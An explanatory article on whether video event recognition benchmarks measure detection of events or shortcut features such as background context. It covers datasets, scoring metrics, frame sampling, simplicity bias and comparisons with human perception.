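# Do event recognition benchmarks measure detection of the event or reliance on shortcut features?

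## What is event recognition, and how do benchmarks score it?

Event recognition is the task of identifying what happens in a video. An event is something that happens over time, such as a person opening a door, whereas a single photograph can show the person, the door and the room. Programs that recognise events help people search video archives, watch security cameras and get answers about long recordings. Researchers compare these programs on benchmarks, each of which has a fixed collection of videos with known right answers and a rule for scoring a program's answers.

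Event recognition covers several tasks, and a system that is good at one isn't necessarily good at the others. For example, a 30-second clip might show a woman walking into a kitchen, opening the refrigerator, taking out a carton of milk, closing the door and leaving. Depending on the benchmark, a system might have to choose a label for the clip from a list ("opening a refrigerator"), identify when the opening starts and ends, or choose which of four sentences describes what she did before she took out the milk. The question can also be broader (is she making breakfast?) or depend on a detail (did she open the door, or only reach for the handle?).

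### Actions, activities and complex events

Where an event begins and ends is partly a matter of convention, and careful benchmarks write the convention down. The *ActEV TRECVID Evaluation Plan* (2019), the rulebook for a surveillance-video competition organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines when each activity on its list begins and ends. "Open Trunk" begins when the lid of a car's trunk starts to move and ends when it stops. By the same rule, opening the refrigerator lasts from the door's first movement to its last, perhaps a second and a half, and doesn't include walking across the kitchen or handling the milk.

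Describing an object's state before and after an event also helps. *Precondition and Effect Reasoning for Action Recognition* (2021) pairs "opening something" with a closed object beforehand and an open one afterwards, and "closing something" with the reverse. For "pretending to close something without actually closing it", the object is open both before and afterwards.

Opening a refrigerator is an atomic action, which is one movement or one handling of an object that takes seconds. An activity is longer and combines several atomic actions for a purpose, such as fetching the milk. A complex event consists of many actions and activities, often with several people involved. NIST's *TRECVID Multimedia Event Detection 2011 Evaluation* required that such an event occur at a specific place and time, involve people interacting with other people or objects, consist of actions with significant relations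 in time and meaning to the whole, and be directly observable. Its events included "Making a sandwich", "Birthday party" and "Changing a vehicle tire". Opening a refrigerator may well be one step in making a sandwich, but many sandwich videos will lack it, and the same is true of most other steps. A complex event need not contain any single movement that identifies it.

The field does not use these words consistently. In the surveillance rulebook, opening a trunk is an "activity". Sanders and Van Durme (2024), in *A Survey of Video Datasets for Grounded Event Understanding*, reviewed 105 video datasets and found that the notion of an event differs substantially among them. Even a single verb can describe actions that look drastically different. Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017), in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, give the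 example of opening a door, a zipper, a bag and a mouth. In each case, parts move aside to reveal what is behind them, and this shared change defines opening.

### Picking a label: clip classification

In clip classification, the system receives a short clip trimmed to the action and assigns it one label from a fixed list. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the percentage of clips for which the system's highest-ranked label is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the percentage for which the correct label is among the five highest-ranked.

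Three datasets of this type recur in the literature:

- UCF101, which Soomro, Zamir and Shah (2012) put together from YouTube, has 13,320 clips of 101 actions, from archery to typing, with a mean length of about seven seconds. The clips of each action fall into 25 groups, and clips within a group may share a background or an actor.
- Kinetics-400 is much larger. Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017), in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, collected 306,245 clips of about ten seconds, each from a different YouTube video, for 400 actions. They matched video titles to the list of actions, ran image classifiers over single frames to find a likely moment, and kept a clip if at least three paid workers confirmed that a person in it performs the action.
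- Something-Something V2 reverses the procedure: the label comes first, and a paid worker then films it. The workers receive a template such as "Putting [something] on [something]", choose their own objects and act it out in two to six seconds. Mahdisoltani, Fleet and colleagues (2018), in *On the effectiveness of task granularity for transfer learning*, count 220,847 videos in 174 categories, many of them close neighbours, such as putting a thing down and pretending to.

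Scores can be compared with the chance level, the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 0.25% with 400 equally common labels. A Kinetics score of 50% is 200 times chance, but that comparison shows very little because guessing ignores the video entirely. Top-1 accuracy can also count a correct prediction as wrong. A Kinetics clip may show someone texting while driving a car but carry only one of those labels, even though both actions are on the list. Kay and colleagues recommend top-5 accuracy for that reason.

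TRECVID Multimedia Event Detection uses a different score because the system has to find the few videos that show a complex event in a large collection of untrimmed videos. *Bidirectional Multirate Reconstruction for Temporal Modeling in Videos* (2016) describes the later test sets as having 20 events each and about 23,000 videos, averaging two minutes. For each event, the system ranks the videos from most to least likely to show it. Average precision is higher when the relevant videos are nearer the top. If three videos show a birthday party and the system ranks them first, second and fifth, the share of correct videos down to each of those places is 1, 1 and 3/5, and the average precision is the mean of these shares, 0.87. The system's overall score is the mean of its average precision over all events.

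### Saying when it happened: temporal grounding

Temporal grounding is the task of finding when a described event happens in a video. The system receives an untrimmed video and a sentence, such as "a person opens the refrigerator", and returns the event's start and end times. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2017) defined the task this way in *TALL* and built the Charades-STA dataset for it. They started from Charades, a collection of videos of everyday indoor activities with timed activity labels and written descriptions. They split the descriptions into short sentences, matched these to the timed labels by keyword, and had two co-authors check each pair.

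A system will almost never hit the annotated times exactly, so the score measures overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is the length of time that the two intervals share, divided by the length of time that they cover together:

IoU = (time in both intervals) / (time in either interval)

Identical intervals have an IoU of 1, and intervals that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. According to *Multi-Modal Interaction Graph Convolutional Network for Temporal Language Localization in Videos* (2021), a Charades-STA video lasts 30 seconds on average and the annotated moment lasts eight. Suppose the event runs from second 10 to second 18 and the system answers 12 to 20. The intervals share six seconds (12 to 18) and together cover ten (10 to 20), so the IoU is 0.6. If the system answered 13 to 21 instead, the intervals would share five seconds and together cover eleven, and the IoU would drop to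 0.45.

"Recall at 1, IoU = 0.5" is the percentage of sentences for which the system's first answer has an IoU above 0.5. The answer of 12 to 20 seconds counts as a hit and 13 to 21 as a miss, although they differ by only one second. For an eight-second event, an answer of the right length can be just under 2.7 seconds early or late and still count as a hit. Returning the whole 30-second video counts as a miss, because its IoU is only 8/30, or 0.27.

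Grounding looks like a more direct test of event recognition than labelling because the system must locate the event in time, but the task assumes that the event occurs somewhere in the video. The surveillance competition's footage, by contrast, includes long stretches with no activity, so NIST scores false alarms as well as misses.

### Choosing an answer: video question answering

Video language models are language models that also take video frames as input and answer in text. Benchmarks test most of them with multiple-choice questions. The model receives a video, a question and a few options, and its score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly.

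*EgoSchema* (Mangalam, Akshulakov and Malik, 2023) has more than 5,000 such questions about three-minute clips filmed with body-worn cameras. Language models drafted the questions and options from written narrations of the footage, and human annotators then filtered them. Each question has five options, so the chance level is 20%. Most questions concern the overall course of a clip. In one example, a man shows the camera wearer a card game. A system has to recognise atomic actions such as shuffling, see that they are part of organising the deck, and work out what the two people are doing overall.

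Video-MME covers more kinds of video. Fu, Dai and colleagues (2024) selected 900 videos, between 11 seconds and an hour long, ranging from sports to documentaries to magic shows. Annotators watched each video and wrote three questions about it, each with four options. The benchmark is still in use, for example in *OmniVideo-R1* (2026). Random guessing would score about 25%, while always choosing option B would score 27.2% because B is the right answer slightly more often than chance.

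Guessing can raise scores substantially on these multiple-choice tests. If a system knows the answer to a share *k* of four-option questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 75% then corresponds to knowing two-thirds of the answers. This model is simplified, because real systems can often rule out one or two options and guess among those that remain.

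The difficulty of a multiple-choice question depends on its wrong options. One version of the refrigerator question could use "She waters the plants", "She ties her shoes" and "She reads a newspaper". Another could use "She closes the refrigerator", "She wipes the refrigerator" and "She leans on the refrigerator". The video, right answer and chance level are the same in both versions, but only the second requires a system to distinguish between actions involving a refrigerator.

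Mangalam and colleagues introduced the certificate length to measure how much of a video a question involves. It is the total length of the clips a person must watch to be convinced that the answer is right. The median in EgoSchema is about 100 seconds. In Video-MME, Fu and colleagues estimate that it ranges from 26 seconds for the short videos to almost 15 minutes for the long ones. Questions like these test memory and inference as well as the recognition of individual events, and a single accuracy figure combines all three.

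### How the systems take in video

A video is a sequence of still images, usually 24 to 30 a second. The oldest recognition systems that still matter classify short clips. *A Large-scale Study of Spatiotemporal Representation Learning* (2023) sorts them into three designs. A two-dimensional convolutional network applies small filters to each frame separately, each responding to a local pattern such as an edge or a texture, and then combines the results across frames. In a three-dimensional network, the filters also extend over neighbouring frames, so they can respond to movement. A transformer cuts the clip into patches and calculates how much weight each patch should give to others, including those from other frames. None of the three designs performed best on all 18 of the study's datasets.

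All of them take only a short sample of video. In *Scaling 4D Representations* (2024), the input for Something-Something V2 is 16 frames, taken as every other frame of a video at 12 frames per second. That spans about two and a half seconds, which may cover all of the shortest clips but covers less than half of the longest.

Image-text encoders were developed for still images but are also used on video. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. These models are trained on images and their captions to turn an image and a sentence into lists of numbers that are close together if the two match. To classify a video, one can run the encoder on each frame, average the results and choose the label closest to that average. This requires no training on video. But the average is the same whatever order the frames come in, so the method treats the video as a "bag of frames" and ignores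 their order.

Video language models build on encoders of this kind. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a video encoder turns the frames into numerical features, a connector converts these into a form the language model accepts, and the language model processes them along with the words of the question. Every frame uses part of the model's context, the limited amount of input it can handle at once, so someone has to decide how many frames to include. The common choice is to sample them at even intervals.

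In the 2024 tests on Video-MME, the number of frames given to a model ranged from four per video for one model to 384 for GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Pro received one frame every second, or every two seconds for the long videos. Context windows have grown since, and Wu and colleagues cite 256,000 tokens (the units in which a language model handles its input) for the more recent Qwen3-VL. If a frame takes 250 tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration, Qwen3-VL could fit about a thousand frames, or one every 3.5 seconds of an hour-long film.

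These intervals matter a great deal for brief events. If frames are *s* seconds apart and an event lasts *d* seconds, where *d* is less than *s*, the chance that a frame falls within the event is *d*/*s*. Nine frames spread over a three-minute clip are 20 seconds apart, so a refrigerator door that takes 1.5 seconds to open has a 7.5% chance of appearing in motion in at least one frame. The chance is 16% with 384 frames over an hour, and 75% with a frame every two seconds. Even then, the system may get only one image of a half-open door, which doesn't show whether the door is opening or closing.

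Sometimes the event can be inferred from the frames before and after it. If a door is closed in one frame and open in the next, it must have been opened in between. But the woman in the kitchen shuts the door again after a few seconds. If both frames show it closed, the input doesn't contain the event, and even a very good model can't recover it. People do no better. Mangalam and colleagues print nine evenly spaced frames from one of their clips and say that a person cannot answer the question from those alone.

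The system still has to choose an option, though, and it may choose correctly. The frames show a kitchen, a refrigerator and a carton of milk on the counter, and perhaps only one of the four sentences mentions a refrigerator. A system that inferred the answer from the kitchen and the wording of the options gets the same mark as one that followed the door from closed to open. How much of these benchmark scores comes from detecting the event, and how much from shortcut features, which predict the right answer on the benchmark but stop predicting it when conditions change?

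## What would count as detecting the event?

The idea of a shortcut feature comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which sorts the rules a trained system might follow by how widely they work. Some rules work only on the training examples, as when a system has memorised them. Others also work on new examples from the same source, which is what most benchmarks provide. Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut if it fails on examples that differ systematically from the training data, and the intended solution if it keeps working on them in the way people meant it to.

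They illustrate this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small neural network learned to tell them apart and did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers changed the layout, the network did no better than guessing, because it had learned the locations rather than the shapes. Counting white pixels would have worked too, since the moons were smaller. Test pictures with the original layout can't show which of these rules a network follows, however many are used, because shape, location and size all give the same answers on them.

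The account doesn't settle which solution is the intended one. Geirhos and colleagues write that this is "in the eye of the beholder", although people often have clear expectations. Suppose a system labels a clip "swimming" whenever it contains a pool. That may be good enough for someone sorting holiday videos, but not for a lifeguard who wants to know whether the person in the water is still swimming. Whether the pool is a shortcut depends on what the tester claims to measure and which conditions change. The test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the claimed ability, also depends on that claim. Every rule fails under some change in conditions, and even an excellent swimming detector will fail in the dark. A tester therefore has to state what the test is supposed to measure and under which changes a system should still answer correctly.

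### Four kinds of video

The tester can vary whether the event happens and whether it has its usual context, which gives four kinds of video. In this example, the event is the opening of a refrigerator and the usual context is a kitchen.

| | Usual context | Unusual context |
|---|---|---|
| Event present | A woman opens a refrigerator in a kitchen | She opens it in a garage |
| Event absent | The refrigerator stays shut in a kitchen | It stays shut in a garage |

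The refrigerator is in all four videos because the event requires one. For each video, the system is asked whether she opens the refrigerator. If it detects the event, its answer changes when the event changes and the context stays the same, but not when only the context changes.

Two numbers measure this. The event effect is how much the system's rate of "yes" answers rises when the event is present, averaged over the two contexts. The context effect is how much that rate rises when the context is the usual one, averaged over videos with and without the event. The table gives invented rates for three systems.

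| System | Opens, kitchen | Stays shut, kitchen | Opens, garage | Stays shut, garage | Event effect | Context effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 95% | 5% | 93% | 3% | 90 points | 2 points |
| Context reader | 90% | 88% | 10% | 8% | 2 points | 80 points |
| Mixture | 95% | 45% | 55% | 5% | 50 points | 40 points |

For the mixture, the event raises the rate by 50 points in both the kitchen (95 − 45) and the garage (55 − 5), so the event effect is 50 points. The kitchen raises the rate by 40 points whether the door opens (95 − 55) or stays shut (45 − 5).

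A benchmark may contain few videos that separate these systems. If its clips of refrigerators opening come from kitchens and its other clips come from elsewhere, it tests only "opens, kitchen" and "stays shut, garage". On equal numbers of those, the detector is right 96% of the time, the mixture 95% and the context reader 91%. On the other two kinds of video, "opens, garage" and "stays shut, kitchen", they are right 94%, 55% and 11% of the time.

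In the videos without the event, it is better to have the woman wipe the refrigerator door, or reach for the handle and let go, than to have her stand still. If she stands still, a system that outputs "yes" for any movement near a refrigerator will appear to detect the event.

### Enough and needed

The evidence of an event is whatever in the video shows that it happened, such as the door's movement or its change from closed to open. This evidence is *enough* if a system can use it to answer correctly without relying on the kitchen background. The garage videos in which the door opens test this. The evidence is *needed* if the system won't answer "yes" without it, which the kitchen videos in which the door stays shut test.

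A system can pass one of these tests and fail the other. For example, a system that answers "yes" if the input shows an opening door or a kitchen might have rates of 95%, 90%, 90% and 5%, in the order of the table. The evidence is enough to produce a "yes" but isn't necessary. If the system instead answers "yes" only when the input shows an opening door in a kitchen, its rates might be 95%, 10%, 10% and 5%. The evidence is then necessary, but it isn't enough without the kitchen. The average event effect and the average context effect are both 45 points in each case, so a tester should report all four rates to show the difference.

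The distinction also limits what one can conclude from removing the event. If someone cuts the moment when the door opens from the video and the system still gives the right answer, the system didn't need that evidence, but it might still have been able to use it.

### Hard cases

All this assumes that a tester can separate an event from its context, which is difficult for some events.

Water is part of swimming, so no video can show swimming without it. Lane ropes and swimsuits aren't part of it, because people also swim in lakes and in their clothes. A tester can use videos of a person swimming and standing still in both a pool and a flooded street, so that all four kinds of video contain water. For *Perception of biological motion in visual agnosia*, researchers filmed an actor performing swimming movements in front of a blue background. He wasn't in water, so "swimming" is correct as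 a label for the movement but not for the event.

Mimed actions raise a similar problem. Someone who mimes opening a refrigerator makes the right movements, but no door opens. Some researchers use mime videos to test whether a system follows movement or scenery, and such a test can accept "opening a refrigerator" as correct. The same answer is wrong if the system is supposed to report what happened to the door.

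Sometimes a video doesn't show the event itself. Suppose a glass stands at the edge of a table, the camera turns away, and when it turns back there are shards on the floor. A viewer can correctly infer from this change that the glass broke, and a system that relies on the same evidence isn't taking a shortcut. The shards alone are good evidence that a glass broke at some time, but poor evidence that one broke during the clip, because they may have been there from the start. A test of whether a system can tell that a glass broke during the clip should therefore include videos in which the shards are on the floor from the first frame.

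Ignoring the order of steps isn't always a fault. When someone makes coffee, the milk can go in the cup first or last, so a system that ignores when it's added is behaving correctly. Other steps have a fixed order, since the water has to pass through the grounds before anyone can pour the coffee. For the videos without the event, the tester could film someone using the same objects for another purpose, such as cleaning the coffee machine.

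A birthday party is harder still, because without the cake, candles, presents and guests there may be no party left to detect. None of these is strictly necessary, but together they are much of what makes a gathering a birthday party. Sanders and Van Durme note that some datasets represent a video of a baseball pitcher by the verb alone, as "throwing", while others include the participants, as "a pitcher throwing a baseball". Including the participants makes the ball part of the event rather than context.

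For a birthday party, the tester has to decide which objects are essential to the event. Balloons are decoration, so a system should recognise a party without them. A room with balloons and a cake but no guests isn't yet a party, and a system shouldn't label it as one. Reasonable testers may disagree about whether a party needs a cake, and their scores will then measure slightly different things, even if they all call the task "recognising birthday parties".

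### How people recognise actions

People use context too, so it may seem unfair to fault a machine for using it. Geirhos and colleagues note that people react faster to an object in its expected surroundings. People can also often recognise an action from a single frame, such as cycling from a photograph of someone on a bicycle.

This is a good objection to any rule that forbids using context, but a weaker one to the four-way test. Suppose that the refrigerator opens in half of all kitchen clips and a tenth of all garage clips. A blurry clip shows a movement that is twice as likely if the door opens as if it doesn't. A viewer who weighs this correctly will put the chance of an opening at 67% in the kitchen and 18% in the garage. If the clip is sharp and shows something a thousand times as likely if the door opens, the chances are 99.9% and 99.1%. Context should therefore matter when the event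 is hard to see and make almost no difference when it is clear, so the four-way test needs videos in which people can easily see whether the event happens. According to Geirhos and colleagues, missing context affects people's answers much less than those of neural networks.

Psychologists have also studied what people recognise with almost all context removed. In his "point-light" films, Gunnar Johansson (1973) attached small lights to actors' joints so that viewers saw only about a dozen moving dots. *Four-Day-Old Human Neonates Look Longer at Non-Biological Motions of a Single Point-of-Light* summarises adults' reports of a vivid impression of a person walking, dancing or cycling. Viewers recognised the movement in only about 200 milliseconds, but they recognised nothing in single frames.

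The arrangement of the dots matters as well as their movement. Researchers can scramble a display by swapping the dots' positions while keeping each dot's path, as in *Action and Emotion Recognition from Point Light Displays*. Viewers don't see a moving person in scrambled dots or in one dot alone, according to *Distinct Biological Motion Perception in Autism Spectrum Disorder*.

These films show no room, clothes or bicycle, so people can recognise several actions from the moving body alone. It is less clear whether they rely only on its motion. *Perception of biological motion from size-invariant body representations* cites patients with severe deficits in motion perception who could still recognise point-light figures, perhaps from the form of the body. *Fast, invariant representation for human action in the visual system* (2016) concludes that the brain's rapid response to actions seems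 to require both form and motion. Johansson's films also don't show that people need motion to recognise actions in ordinary video, which contains much more information.

In *Minimal videos*, Ben-Yosef, Kreiman and Ullman (2020) examined that question by finding the smallest clips that people can still recognise. They started with 18 snippets from UCF101 of actions such as rowing, mopping and playing the violin. They reduced each snippet to two to five grey frames of 50 by 50 pixels, about half a second apart, and played these in a loop. Then they made slightly smaller versions by cropping a corner, lowering the resolution or removing a frame. Thirty online participants described each version, and it counted as recognisable if more than half of them named both the object and the action. The researchers kept reducing the recognisable versions until none of the smaller versions was recognisable.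 About 4,000 people took part, and nobody saw two versions of the same action.

The search produced 20 minimal videos, each with two frames of about 20 by 20 pixels. On average, 71% of participants recognised them. Recognition fell to 28% for the cropped or lower-resolution versions and to 16% for single frames. For comparison, 94% recognised the original clips, which averaged 175 colour frames.

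The search stopped only when every reduced version fell to 50% recognition or below, so some drop was inevitable, but it could have been much smaller. In the mopping clip, recognition fell from 69% with both frames to 3% and 6% with either frame alone, although the two frames looked very similar. The researchers also checked whether recognition fell simply because people lost the detail in the missing frame. When they showed both frames side by side, recognition averaged 27%, not significantly better than the 21% for the more recognisable of the two frames, so people needed to see the frames one after the other.

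People no longer needed motion when the picture was larger. In one example, they couldn't recognise violin playing from a single frame of 14 by 14 pixels, but they could from one of 20 by 20. Ben-Yosef and colleagues found the same in all six examples they tried. People could also recognise a cropped clip again after the researchers added one more frame. Motion and spatial detail can substitute for each other, so whether people need motion depends on what else they can see. Similarly, a system that labels full-size videos correctly from single frames doesn't need motion for those videos, but it may still be able to use motion when a single frame isn't enough.

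Ben-Yosef and colleagues then tested neural networks on the 20 minimal videos. One three-dimensional network labelled none of them correctly, and a larger one labelled one. They also trained a network on 25 tiny rowing clips and 10,000 clips of other things. It separated new rowing clips from the rest well, with an average precision of 0.94, but reductions in size and resolution hardly affected its performance. When the researchers set its threshold so that it accepted as many minimal rowing clips as people had recognised, it accepted only 2 percentage points fewer of the reduced clips, whereas people's recognition fell by 63 points.

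Losing a frame had a large effect on both the network (78 points) and people (68 points). That similarity is hard to interpret because the network's missing frame was replaced with visual noise, and the network may have reacted to the noise.

These networks are now old. *Human-AI Divergence in Ego-centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (2026) extends the approach to first-person videos and a recent video model, using cropped clips and clips with their frames out of order.

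### Performance and competence

The minimal videos may not be enough to conclude that the networks recognised actions in a fundamentally different way from people, because a system's performance can understate its competence. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains that competence is what a system knows and performance is what it does when tested. For example, babies stare longer at an object that floats in the air than at one that rests on a surface, which suggests they know something about gravity. When a baby drops a toy, it may only show that they can't control their hands very well.

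Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines should allow for such obstacles. Researchers can give machines human limits, for instance by blurring their input as the eye does, or give people the limits of machines. For example, image networks confidently label certain meaningless patterns as objects such as a crossword puzzle. Nobody would do this spontaneously, but a network has to choose a label from its list. When Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose from the same kind of list, people agreed with the network more often than expected by chance.

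A third way is to adapt the task to people and networks separately. This matters for the minimal videos because Ben-Yosef and colleagues selected them with human viewers and then showed them to networks. In earlier work with still images, people's accuracy dropped abruptly below a certain patch size, while networks' accuracy declined gradually. Firestone reports that when other researchers searched for the smallest patches that networks could recognise, the networks' accuracy dropped abruptly too. The networks still relied on different parts of the picture than people did, but the abrupt drop was no longer evidence that people recognise things by a fundamentally different process. A similar search might also change the comparison for videos.

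The most obvious obstacle for a video system is its input, because the sampled frames may miss the event. A wrong answer then doesn't show whether the system can recognise the event. A fair comparison with people gives them the same frames, resolution and answer options. The form of the answer can also be an obstacle. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites Hu and Frank's finding that additional task demands can mask what a model can do. For example, a video language model might follow the event but fail because the question is convoluted.

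Testers should also measure how well people do rather than assume they are perfect. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner warns against scoring machines by an inflated idea of human ability. In the four-way test, people would probably not say "yes" to every video with the event and "no" to every other video, so the detector should be compared with the rates people actually reach.

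If testers allow for obstacles, they could excuse any failure by supposing that the system has a hidden ability. Firestone's answer is to remove the obstacle and test again. Researchers who thought that chimpanzees might lack only the vocal tract for speech taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim, who still didn't learn its grammar. Similarly, nine image networks performed at or near chance when they judged whether two shapes were the same, even though the pictures were simple and people needed only a few examples. In such cases it becomes reasonable to conclude that the ability is missing. A tester who blames sparse frames for a video system's failure can supply more frames and see whether the event effect rises.

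High scores need just as much scrutiny. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint. They recommend not crediting a system with a high-level ability if shortcut learning can adequately explain its results. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a system detects events, though Firestone also places a burden on those who say it can't.

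An experiment with still images shows why both are reasonable. Many networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant". When Geirhos and other researchers trained networks on pictures whose texture no longer indicated the right label, the networks began to label it "cat". The networks had been able to learn shape, but their earlier training had not required it.

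## Why do trained systems settle for features that accompany the event?

The networks that learned texture could have learned shape, so their shortcut came partly from the training pictures and partly from how training works. In video, too, the training clips have to contain a feature that usually accompanies the event, and training has to make the network rely on it. Collecting different clips can remove that feature, but the clips alone don't explain why networks sometimes rely on such a feature even when the event would predict the label better.

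### The data make the shortcut available

Many benchmark videos come from the web, and people don't film actions in random places. A search for "swimming" will return mostly videos of pools, often with lane ropes and a camera at the poolside. The pool is a static cue, meaning information available in a single frame. Researchers can add to this bias when they select clips. The image classifiers that helped select the Kinetics clips probably favoured those in which a single frame is enough to identify the action.

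Li and Vasconcelos (2019), in *REPAIR*, show how badly such a cue can distort benchmark results. They coloured the digits in MNIST, a standard collection of grey handwritten digits, so that, for example, most sevens had a similar colour. They trained a small network on the coloured digits and tested it on new coloured digits and on the original grey ones. When the link between colour and digit was strongest, the network did very well on the coloured test but fell close to the chance level of 10% on the grey one, because it had learned the colours and almost nothing about the shapes.

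The coloured test set couldn't reveal this because its colours matched those of the training set. Li and Vasconcelos point out that most benchmarks have the same weakness, since researchers usually collect test and training videos in the same way. Backgrounds, objects and even kinds of motion can then be shortcuts, as the colours were. The effect varies by action. In an analysis of CLIP, *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) found that backgrounds had the most influence when they were distinctive and consistently paired with an action.

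A numerical example shows what happens to a system that relies on pools. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of swimming clips and other clips, and a pool appears in 95% of the swimming clips and 5% of the others. A pool reader answers "swimming" whenever it finds a pool. If pools appear in a share *a* of the swimming clips and a share *b* of the others, then

accuracy = (*a* + 1 − *b*) / 2

The table compares the pool reader with a movement detector that is right on 90% of clips, wherever people filmed them.

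| Test set | Swimming clips with a pool | Other clips with a pool | Pool reader | Movement detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the training set | 95% | 5% | 95% | 90% |
| More varied places | 80% | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| Pools uninformative | 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Pools misleading | 5% | 95% | 5% | 90% |

The pool reader beats the movement detector by five points on the matching test set, but does no better than chance once pools are equally common in both groups. A lifeguard who chose by benchmark score would therefore pick the wrong system. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) describes the same pattern in real use: systems that rely on static cues seem to work better, but often don't in practice.

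Combining the pool and movement cues doesn't improve accuracy here. If their errors are independent, a clip with a pool but no apparent swimming movement is still a swimming clip 68% of the time (0.95 × 0.10 against 0.05 × 0.90). The best rule on this benchmark is to follow the pool whenever the cues disagree, which is 95% accurate, the same as using the pool alone. A system that follows this rule has learned its data correctly. But if the movement detector were right 99% of the time, the best rule would be to follow the movement, and the data alone could no longer explain why a system followed the pool.

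### Training favours features that are easy to learn

Networks can rely on the worse cue. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using artificial data in which each example was a list of numbers (50 by default) with one of two labels.

One of the numbers was a simple feature, usually positive for one label and negative for the other. For 10% of examples, the researchers drew it from a narrow band around zero regardless of the label. Its sign matched the label in only half of those examples, so it predicted the label 95% of the time overall. Each of the other numbers predicted the label perfectly, but its range was divided into seven bands that alternated between the two labels, so a network had to learn six boundaries instead of one.

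Shah and colleagues trained small networks on these data and searched for the best training settings. The networks reached about 95% accuracy on new examples, the highest possible with the simple feature alone. When the researchers replaced the simple feature with values from randomly chosen examples, accuracy fell to 50%. Replacing all the complicated features at once in the same way did not change accuracy, so the networks weren't using them.

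The same networks could learn the complicated features, and reached 100% accuracy when the simple feature was absent from the data. Including the simple feature, which was right 95% of the time, lowered their accuracy by five points. They still classified between 98% and almost 100% of the training examples correctly, which suggests that they memorised many of the exceptions to the simple feature rather than learning a rule that would have covered them.

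This tendency of training to find simple rules is called simplicity bias. One explanation lies in how networks learn. With the usual training objective, each example changes the network in proportion to its remaining error, the gap between 100% and the probability that the network gives the right label. Take the swimming clips again, and suppose that movement is a perfect cue. At the start, the network gives each label 50%, so the average gap is 0.5. If it learns the pool first, it gives the right label 95% on typical clips and 5% on the exceptions, and the average gap becomes

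0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

The pressure to learn the movement is now about a fifth of what it was, although learning it would still correct every mistake. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect in real images. Networks learned from a few coarse patterns, which then crowded out many finer patterns that predicted the label better. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) also found in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* that image networks first use correlations between pairs of pixels and only later use the information that encodes edges.

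Shah and colleagues repeated their test with pictures made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed a car with every 0 and a truck with every 1. Four standard image networks all reached 100% accuracy, and swapping the vehicles did not change their answers. The vehicles were useful evidence, since one of the four networks was right 95.4% of the time when trained on them alone. But the digits were both easier to learn and more reliable, so this result is weaker than the one with the number lists.

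It may also understate what the networks had learned. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examined these two-part pictures, looking only at what it treats as a network's most important components, and found that networks do generally respond to the vehicles. A network might therefore have learned a feature that has no visible effect on its answers.

A feature can also be easy to learn because it takes up a lot of the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In one experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. When the circle was much larger, the network relied on its colour more than the statistically best classifier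 would, even when the square's colour was the better predictor.

The same team used photographs of birds against different backgrounds. The bird indicated the right label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in front of the "wrong" background fell much further than it would have for the best possible classifier. Accuracy on those pictures rose when the researchers made the background smaller or removed its colour.

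Hermann and colleagues worked with still images, but their result suggests that an event in a video is at a serious disadvantage to its surroundings. If a refrigerator door fills a fifth of the picture and moves for 1.5 seconds of a ten-second clip, the movement takes up 3% of the clip's pixels, while the kitchen fills most of every frame. The data can make this worse. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's availability was higher when the shortcut was more strongly correlated with the right label.

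Most of this evidence comes from artificial or heavily altered data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier researchers chose such data because there was no general definition of a "feature". It's obvious which feature is which with digits and vehicles, but posture, movement and splashing water are much harder to separate in a video of someone swimming.

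### Does more data help?

Li and Vasconcelos argue that collecting more data in the same way won't remove a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, find that it sometimes does. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. With *N* examples, the length of that description in bits is

total cost = cost of the rule + *N* × cost per label

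A simple rule takes fewer bits to describe but leaves more uncertainty about each label. For example, a pool rule that is right 95% of the time leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty per clip, and a movement rule that is right 99% of the time leaves 0.08. If the movement rule takes 20,000 more bits to describe, it needs fewer bits in total, counting both the rule and the labels, only after about 97,000 clips. That number would rise to about 330,000 if the pool rule were right 98% of the time. If the pool rule were right 99% of the time, the movement rule would always need more bits in total.

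This largely resolves the disagreement. In the most strongly coloured digits, colour predicted the digit so well that more of the same data did little to push the network towards learning shapes. More data helps when it contains enough exceptions to the shortcut, and more varied data contains more of them. On this account, a network must be able to learn the harder rule, and the rule's benefit must also outweigh its added difficulty. That may be why the networks in the 2020 experiment kept relying on the simple number.

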